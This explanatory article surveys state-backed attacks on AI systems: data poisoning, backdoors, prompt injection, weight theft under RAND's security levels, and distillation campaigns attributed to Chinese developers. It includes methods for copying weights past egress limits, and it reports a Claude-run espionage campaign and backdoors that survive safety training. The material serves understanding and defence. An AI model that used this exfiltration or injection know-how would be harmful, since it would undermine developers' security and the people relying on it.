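# State-backed attacks on AI systems and state use of deepfakes and other generated deception

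## How AI systems are built and what counts as a state-backed attack

A state-backed attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an operation that steals, copies, corrupts, fools or disables the system, carried out by a government or by a group that a government directs, pays or knowingly shelters. Governments also use AI against people, to write propaganda and to make deepfakes, which are images, audio or video generated or altered by AI that show a real or invented person doing or saying something that never happened. Both practices grew out of computer espionage and covert propaganda, and most of the terms used to judge them come from those older practices.

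### From web pages to a chatbot's answer

To build a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, engineers first collect more text than anyone could read, most of it from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion adjustable numbers may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for efficient training. An attacker who controls some of the source pages can try data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to make the finished model misbehave. This can be done without a break-in. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of those domains and change what they serve.

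Training then happens in stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Afterwards, people write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts, and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. These later stages use much less data, of much higher quality, and a hostile contributor could tamper with that too. Many developers skip pre-training and start from somebody else's model, which may contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers cited by Vassilev and colleagues found that backdoors can survive both a new owner's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

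The finished weights hold the model's abilities, so anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some developers publish their weights, so spies have no need to steal them. Most companies with a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) keep the weights secret and sell access through an API, which lets software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

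API customers have no access to a model's weights, but they can use its answers to train another model. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker cannot recover an exact copy of a model by querying it. But a rival may only need an imitation that does roughly as well on the tasks it cares about, which is an easier goal.

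Once a model is in use, its input includes more than users' questions. The developer puts standing instructions before each conversation, and many chatbots fetch web pages or documents when they answer, which is called retrieval. The model receives all of this as a single stream of text, with no separate channel for instructions, so an attacker can hide commands in a web page that the system may follow. This is called prompt injection, and it is more dangerous when the system is an agent that can run code or send messages. Propagandists can exploit this reliance on outside text without hidden commands, by publishing large amounts of material for chatbots to absorb or cite (LLM grooming). Models that interpret images are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model misreads them. In one well-known case, researchers altered stop signs so that a vision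 model misclassified them as speed limit signs.

Underneath all this lie outside code libraries, rented cloud servers, data centres and a power supply. A saboteur who cuts the power needs to know nothing about machine learning. The attacks differ greatly in what they demand of the attacker:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The developer's network, or an insider | A working copy |
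| Distillation | Accounts that can query the model | An imitation |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Part of the training data, or a model others build on | Hidden or degraded behaviour |
| LLM grooming | Web pages that crawlers and search tools find | Chatbots that repeat a claim |
| Adversarial examples, prompt injection | The image, page or message the system takes in | A misreading, or an obeyed command |
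| Attacks on suppliers and infrastructure | A supplier's software, or the physical site | A way in, or an outage |

### Espionage, sabotage and influence

Only the attacks in the first and last rows require the kind of break-in to computer systems that people associate with state hackers. A government's aim in an attack is a separate matter, usually classified as espionage, sabotage or influence.

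*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes espionage by a group with suspected ties to the Russian state. The group stole the complete software development kit of a drone vision system, spent several days reverse-engineering the design, and learned the parts list, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

The standard example of sabotage is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. Neither government has acknowledged responsibility, and lawyers still describe the attribution as unproved.

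The theft of Democratic Party documents during the 2016 American election is an example of an attack aimed at influence. A persona called Guccifer 2.0 claimed the hack and passed documents to the press. *Honing Cyber Attribution* recounts that the security company CrowdStrike and others linked the hack to two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29.

Governments tolerate some of these aims more than others. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from the European think tank Interface, says that all governments practise espionage and grudgingly put up with it, but argues for a firm response to physical disruption and election interference. A spy and a saboteur may need the same foothold, however, so an investigator who finds a hidden account inside a power company or data centre operator may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to copy files or to switch something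 off later.

The Russian-linked operation also involved AI as both a target and a tool. The group targeted the drone software and used Claude to build phishing sites, sort stolen mail and rewrite malware whenever security products detected it. Hacking a ministry with the help of AI is not an attack on AI, and most such cases belong to the general history of cyber operations. They are relevant here because deepfakes and generated propaganda are also uses of AI, and because these cases are some of the best public evidence of what state operators can now do with it.

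### How close a government has to be

Governments sometimes use outsiders to carry out attacks. In *Beyond Attribution*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Healey (2012) proposed a ten-level scale of state responsibility that runs from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated". Interface counts an attack as state-backed if it reaches the fourth level, "state-encouraged", or higher. An attack that officials ignore but do not encourage falls below that cut-off. The attackers whom accusers link to a state include intelligence officers, military hackers, private contractors, criminals whom a government protects, and companies that act for their own profit with officials' knowledge. An accusation of state backing therefore means little unless the accuser specifies which kind of attacker was involved.

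International law requires a much closer link between attacker and government than Interface does. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), written by a joint Chinese and European group of lawyers, sets out the rules. A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, even when their officers exceed orders, but not for an officer who hacks purely for private gain. It is responsible for what a contractor does if its law gives the firm governmental powers, or if the firm acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

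The meaning of "control" is disputed. The majority view requires effective control, meaning that the state controls the particular operation from start to finish and could stop it. For example, a government might secretly hire a software company to plant malicious code in a widely used program, oversee the work and make sure the product reaches its targets. A minority prefers a less strict test of overall control, which is met if the state supports a group and helps organise or plan its activities. Judges developed that test for organised armed groups, and a loose collective of hackers may not be organised enough to meet it.

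Neither test covers criminals whom a state merely shelters. In Chen and colleagues' reading, a state does not make an operation its own just by harbouring hackers, funding them, giving them tools or tolerating their work. The group's European members add that a state must still stop a wrongful operation under way from its territory. A government that shelters hackers may well breach that duty, but that is different from carrying out an attack. Mere knowledge of what a company is doing is even weaker grounds for attributing the company's actions to the state, so the distillation campaigns against American AI developers are hard to classify.

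The difference matters because a victim state may take countermeasures, steps that would otherwise be illegal, only against the state responsible for a wrongful act. If it targets the wrong state, it becomes a wrongdoer itself. Healey thought policymakers were asking the wrong question, because "who is to blame?" can matter more to them than "who did it?" He wanted nations to answer for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out. This is a useful guide to diplomatic pressure but a risky rule of evidence, since attackers routinely work through machines in other countries. Chen and colleagues also find no rule in existing law that would require a state to prove its innocence when an attack comes from its territory.

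### Working out who did it

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation. Because investigators seldom catch an attacker in the act, they collect traces and match them to the habits of known groups, as the Washington think tank ORF America (2023) describes. A server or an unusual piece of code that appears in two campaigns suggests that the same operator ran both. Timestamps may cluster in the office hours of one time zone and be absent on public holidays there. The choice of victims also narrows the list of suspects, because few governments want to read the email of Ukrainian drone suppliers. This evidence doesn't show who gave the order, which an agency can usually establish only through a human source or an intercepted conversation.

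A single trace is weak evidence of who carried out an attack. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework*, a security vendor's account of its own method, notes that any attacker can reuse infrastructure, buy malware or copy another group's lures, so analysts look for patterns that agree across several kinds of evidence. AI has weakened some older clues. Anthropic writes that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because lone operators now sustain campaigns that recently took a skilled team. Malware that AI agents rebuild after every detection should also be harder to match with earlier samples.

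Analysts then state how sure they are, in terms such as "high confidence", which readers often mistake for a probability. In American intelligence writing, a probability is how likely something is, while a confidence level is how far the analyst trusts the basis for that estimate, above all the sources. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, gives a made-up example: an analyst can sensibly write with moderate confidence that a country will "probably" invade its neighbour, but it makes no sense to write with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" do so. The paper also harshly criticises actual practice. The 2007 directive that required confidence levels never defined them, agencies chose their own criteria, and analysts seem to default to "moderate".

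The phrase "high confidence" has an even less fixed meaning when a private company uses it. In November 2025 Anthropic attributed an espionage campaign run largely by Claude to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence". No independent agency had confirmed this when Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) appeared, and a policy analyst who praised the company's openness still asked how it had identified the attackers. Anthropic was more guarded in the Russian case of 2026, calling its attribution "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29.

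Accusers hold evidence back because publishing it can expose an informant, show attackers which mistakes to correct, or embarrass a victim who cooperated in private. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a think tank later renamed Interface, found that only some official attributions mention evidence and only a few give a level of confidence. American agencies published malware samples from the 2016 hack but offered little forensic proof that Russia was responsible, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, a law review article. No government that has published its view of the law accepts a legal duty to disclose evidence. The Chinese members of the group around Chen and colleagues object that secret evidence raises the risk of a false accusation and of retaliation against the wrong state. Their objection is sound, even though their government is often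 the accused.

A government risks little by denying an attack. Denial helps a guilty government avoid countermeasures and keep using its methods, and an innocent one would deny the attack too. China's embassy in Washington called the 2025 accusation "unfounded speculation", which neither confirms nor refutes it. In 2016, Vladimir Putin praised the leaks as a public good and said that Russia was not behind them "on a state level", a phrase compatible with much of Healey's scale. The praise was also legally safe, because a state takes on responsibility for a private hack by clearly adopting the act as its own, not merely by approving of it.

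Much of the public record comes from companies with an interest in what they report. Security vendors sell protection against the groups they name. AI companies want customers and regulators to see them as vigilant, and Anthropic has long argued for tighter limits on chip exports to China, a case that reports of Chinese hacking strengthen. Anthropic also says it chose its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel, so they don't show how common such operations are. When it reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, it credits their safeguards in the same sentence. But a company gains little by admitting that its product helped spies get into government mailboxes, and nobody else has the records of those sessions. Outside confirmation is the most useful evidence, and it is sometimes available. Two months before Anthropic described how the Russian-linked group hijacked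 hotel WiFi to deliver malware, for example, Microsoft had published its own account of the technique.

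## Stealing model weights and other secrets

Thieves want the weights of frontier models because these models cost a great deal to train but little to run, and a thief pays only to run them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

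### What a thief gains and still lacks

A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model on private machines, where its developer can't monitor how it is used. The Russian-linked group that used Claude to hack Ukrainian and European targets worked through Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could study what the group did and cut off its access. Anthropic could have done neither if the group had been running its own copy of the weights.

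The weights are no use without the model's architecture, the design that specifies how they are combined. RAND thinks the architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from them. The thief also needs serving software, which runs the model efficiently across many chips. Free versions exist, but a developer tunes its own software to its model, so a stolen copy running on free software will probably be slower and cost more to run.

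Running a stolen model also takes chips. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte, so just holding it in memory takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A service for millions of users takes thousands. An intelligence agency can get enough chips to serve a few hundred analysts, but a country that cannot freely buy advanced chips will find it much harder to build an industry on the model.

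Stolen weights also do not give the thief the developer's next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the weights from the techniques and know-how that developers use to build models. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, after two years a rival could train an equally good model from scratch with an eighth of the original computing power. A stolen model therefore loses its value quickly, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But the method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a well-equipped rival would probably want the methods most, and a poorly equipped one would want the weights.

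Some of the most valuable secrets are very small. Experts at a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that an overheard phone call could have given away the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models. A spy might also not need a model's weights after obtaining a discovery that threatened encryption. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat of this kind, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), though American officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

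### The ways in

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. It identified 38 ways to get at the weights and sorted them into nine categories. Four of the categories are ordinary hacking. An attacker can run code through a software flaw, use a stolen password, break the system that checks permissions, or bypass that system, for instance by finding a second copy of the weights on a less protected machine. Attackers can also use old flaws. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

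Another category, specific to AI, includes flaws in machine learning software, prompts that make a model run code, and distillation, which is cheaper than a break-in but produces only an imitation of the model. RAND also lists ways into systems that seem isolated, such as picking up the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Physical attacks range from using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. The last two categories are attacks through suppliers and through people. An intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or have one of its own people apply for a job.

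An attacker may need only one of these routes, so spending more on software security does not make up for careless hiring. RAND found that eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states. A company that has tested its defenses only against criminals may never have checked those eight.

The experts also estimated each kind of attacker's chance of success on each route. In its press summary, RAND (2024) gives an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine learning software, and the best-resourced state more than 80 percent. The experts were judging a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and they counted any step that brought the attacker closer to the weights as a success, so 80 percent is not a state's chance of stealing a frontier model. They agreed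 much less about states than about weaker attackers.

### RAND's two scales

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Defences at each security level should stop most operations by attackers at the same-numbered capacity level.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Who this includes | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
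| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers after easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
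| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

A state that hacks regularly already owns the tools, servers and undisclosed software flaws, so each further operation costs it relatively little. That helps explain the small OC4 budget, which at $100,000 per person leaves little for anything beyond salaries. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations of this size a year. SL4 is therefore the defence against routine work by a major intelligence service, and SL5 the defence against its rare all-out efforts. RAND is less confident about SL5. It defines SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that can "likely" stop the matching attacker, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

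SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, strong login checks and keeping the weights on servers instead of laptops. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level.

SL3 assumes that the attacker already has some access, either as an employee or through an employee's computer. The developer keeps the weights on a small number of dedicated machines and gives fewer people access to them. Those people work through a restricted program that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. The most sensitive actions may need approval from more than one person. An elite outside team with access to the company's code tries to break in, and decoy systems help detect real intruders. The developer also checks its suppliers, including the makers of its air conditioners. SL3 requires two independent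 layers of security, so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

At SL4, the developer relies on hardware instead of software to enforce the rules at the most critical points, because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. One of these rules limits how fast data can leave the weight storage. The developer also uses confidential computing, in which the processor shields the weights from the rest of the machine even while using them. In addition, the developer vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. SL4 requires four independent layers of security.

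SL5 calls for eight, and for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. Except when the model is serving users, its weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody enters the room unsupervised, and even authorised staff cannot carry large amounts of data out of it. Hardware and software must come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier. If a critical system fails, engineers may not be allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

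In 2024 RAND wrote that no developer could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later proposed a purpose-built site for running finished models at SL5, with one-way data links. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and software they could not freely change.

RAND presents all this as guidance, not a formal standard, and its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

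### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Defenders have one natural advantage, which is that the weights of a frontier model are very large. A trillion weights at one byte each make one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. To get the copying time, divide by the speed of the connection:

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
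| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 3 months |

If outgoing data isn't limited, a thief on a fast data centre connection could finish before anyone had read the first alert. A limit of 10 megabits a second would force the thief to use the whole connection for nine days, and monitoring software looks for steady streams of data to unfamiliar addresses.

A limit like this is practical only if customers can still get their answers, and text needs little bandwidth. A group of servers producing 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send 3.2 megabits a second, well within the limit. Images and video need far more, and so does moving a new model between sites. Even text at that rate would add up to a terabyte in about a month, and a patient thief could try to hide the weights in the normal traffic. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some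 considered it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others said it would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

The thief has other ways to get around the limit. Storing each weight in half a byte halves the copying time, usually with some loss of quality. The thief can also use several slow connections at once, or carry a terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive. RAND also notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, far longer than the nine days needed for copying. The limit therefore helps only if every copy of the weights is behind it, so the developer has to gather the copies first. Hardware should enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls a server can switch off one set in software.

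OpenAI protects its weights with a related measure, blocking internet connections unless somebody has specifically approved them, according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting from 2025. This controls where data can go, while a speed limit controls how much can leave through the approved connections. Neither measure does much to protect know-how. A ten-page description of a training method is about 30,000 bytes, which would cross even a 10-megabit-per-second connection in about a fortieth of a second.

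### Where the leading developers stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. It attributed the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters said in a report carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify them. RAND wrote the scale but did not necessarily carry out the assessments. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, supported the ratings on the record, saying the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of what it would take to stop China.

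Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, according to ProtoThema. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the company had already admitted in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

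The August report also described a smaller failure, in which contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access remained available for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of being alerted, and nobody took weights or customer data. The incident was unauthorised use rather than theft, but it shows how far access can spread beyond a developer's own staff.

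Anthropic had chosen to leave part of this gap open. In May 2025 it reported on its ASL-3 protections, which were meant partly to prevent the theft of model weights. The policy behind them covered criminals, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but it excluded insiders working for a state, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. That post argues that even this narrower promise was demanding, because "corporate espionage teams" would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, some of which supply Anthropic's computing power. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic has since set a July 2027 target for broadly hardening its systems against model theft and tampering.

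OpenAI responded to the December report by saying that it gave the security of its models high priority and protected them with several layers of defences, some of which use AI. More details came out in 2025. According to Babel, the company had sharply reduced the number of people who could see algorithms under development. Staff working on o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in shared offices. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms.

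Protecting against theft slows development. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier model to improve its defences against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* puts the pause at more than a month. According to the Israeli news site ynet, a company spokesperson later said it was at least six weeks, and that Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security work and imposed strict limits on the computers used for development. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

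SL4 would require more disruptive measures. Rosen listed isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, and said that such steps could slow the development of models. A company that takes them alone gives its rivals time to catch up, which is a good reason to doubt that the industry will reach SL4 voluntarily. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist skills that no private company has.

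### Known thefts and attempts

No public evidence shows that a state has taken the weights of a frontier model. The December 2026 reports concerned weak defences, and ynet notes that they contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had succeeded in stealing a model from either company. The lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state could also run a stolen model on its own machines for years without selling it or showing it to anyone. A theft would therefore be hard to detect, but that is not evidence that one has happened.

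The weights of leading models have leaked, though not through any known state operation. RAND counts at least one such leak and arguably two, involving models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online in March 2023.

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was committed by an insider and did not involve model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he took thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into a supercomputer. He copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. At the same time,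 he was working with one Chinese technology company and founding another. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each trade-secret count up to ten.

Under American law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The verdict therefore establishes Ding's intent or knowledge, but not that the Chinese government recruited or directed him. He had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, but without evidence of recruitment or direction, his case does not count as state-backed.

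Ding would have been hard to stop with the defences that work best for weights, because he had legitimate access and his files were small. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, or gathering secrets through people, as the most serious threat to this kind of know-how. They worried about spies and bribes, but also about employees who say too much at a conference or party, or take what they know to another company. Even an amateur can exploit some of these weaknesses. The usual remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people understand the whole, but this is awkward in research, where people make progress by talking to one another.

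In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where it builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that they did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That is the only known attribution, and it is weak because it comes from the victim and no police investigation supports it.

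OpenAI disclosed the next publicly known attempt, which failed, in October 2024. It said that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of being based in China, had sent phishing emails to its employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with an error and attached malware that would have given the attackers control of the computer. OpenAI said that its security systems blocked the emails before they reached any work inbox. Being based in China does not mean that the group worked for the Chinese government, and OpenAI did not publish evidence that it did.

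There is also a claim of a successful theft that outsiders cannot check. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, published a study of data centre security in April 2025. The firm said it had learned, in talks with officials and data centre operators, of an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre that stole intellectual property. TIME's *Exclusive Report* names neither the company nor the attackers, and does not say what they took. It could have been weights, but "intellectual property" could mean almost anything.

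The clearest case of suspected state hackers stealing AI technology comes from the drone industry. The Russian-linked group described earlier, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006, took a complete software development kit for a drone vision system. It also exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components in bulk, and it seemed particularly interested in the built-in software for drone control and AI vision. Anthropic does not say whether the kit included the weights of a trained model. Any weights would have belonged to a specialised system much smaller than a frontier model. But such a system may be more useful than a chatbot to an army fighting a war with drones, and the companies that make drone parts are unlikely to be as well defended as OpenAI or Anthropic.

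## Copying a model by collecting its answers

A rival that cannot break into a developer's network can still train its own model on the answers the developer's model gives, a technique called distillation. In 2026 American companies and officials accused eight Chinese companies of doing this without permission on a very large scale. Large developers routinely use distillation on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

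### How one model learns from another

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. They start by choosing prompts for the abilities they want, because the student mostly improves at the skills the prompts require. A company that wants a better programming model, for example, asks for programs. Software sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. The engineers then filter out bad answers. They can check mathematical results, run programs to see if they work, and have a model grade essays. Finally, they train the student on the remaining prompts and answers.

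The teacher model can do more than supply answers. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, also used Claude to judge other models' outputs and clean up the material it had collected. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A student model can practise on its own and learn from such grades, a method called reinforcement learning.

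The reasoning a model writes before it answers is the most valuable material to collect, because it shows the student model how to reach a result. For that reason, Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, but the accused companies put much of their effort into getting the full text.

The final training step can use either of two objectives. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Someone who runs the teacher on their own machines can read all of these probabilities and train the student to match them, by minimising

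loss = − Σ p(w) · log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. An API customer normally sees only the token that the teacher picked, w\*, and has to train on the plain text, by minimising

loss = − log q(w\*)

Suppose the teacher gives "because" a probability of 60 percent, "since" 30 percent and "as" 10 percent, while the student gives them 50, 30 and 20 percent. The first formula uses all three words and gives a loss of 0.94. The second gives 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on which word the teacher picked. Over many picks the average is again 0.94, so plain text carries the same information, but with a lot of noise. An outsider can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more answers, which is one reason to collect them by the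 million. Some APIs reveal the probabilities of a few leading candidates, which helps a little. But only people who hold the teacher's weights can use the first formula in full, so outsiders have to rely on the second.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI has complained of unauthorised distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a committee of the House of Representatives that it saw signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, using new, disguised methods (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI traced most of this activity to China and a little to Russia (Caixin Global, 2026). Google also reported a distillation attack on Gemini, which Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, puts at 100,000 queries.

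On 23 February, Anthropic gave more detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 150,000. Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence of who sent the requests, but Anthropic did not publish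 the underlying records.

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, sent a memo to federal agencies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes him accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American frontier models. Kratsios named no companies, but a day later the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, according to Caixin Global, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

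On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy.

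Some details in the advisory are less well supported than they appear. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the case against DeepSeek as a campaign that fed the training of its V3 and R1 models, and lists Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the American models it targeted. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the three American models came out, so those models can only have contributed to later updates. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but SecureWorld notes that they offered no independent accounting.

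The agencies and Anthropic do not fully agree about Moonshot either. According to Caixin Global, the agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, then Anthropic's top publicly available model. In its own report that month, Anthropic says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to the older Opus models. It describes only one attempt to collect Fable's answers, by Zhipu, which gave up.

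That report covers seven kinds of misuse, with distillation last, and accuses seven Chinese developers. Five of them come with a count:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
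| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, probably to collect customers' exchanges with American models.

These totals do not measure how much training data each company gained, because Anthropic counts all relayed customer requests as distillation. It found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least part of this traffic for training, but relaying requests also has an immediate commercial use, since it gives customers better answers than the company's own model might.

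### Why counting requests is not enough

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. If the load was evenly spread, each account sent a request every 100 seconds. No one types that fast for 24 hours, but a programmer using an AI agent may set off hundreds of requests in a working day, because the agent sends a new one every time it reads a file or runs a test. A provider that blocked every account above, say, 500 requests a day would block Alibaba's accounts but also some of its best customers.

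A distiller can also stay under any such limit by using more accounts. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Xiaomi's traffic averaged about 13, and at either rate an account would look like an occasional user's.

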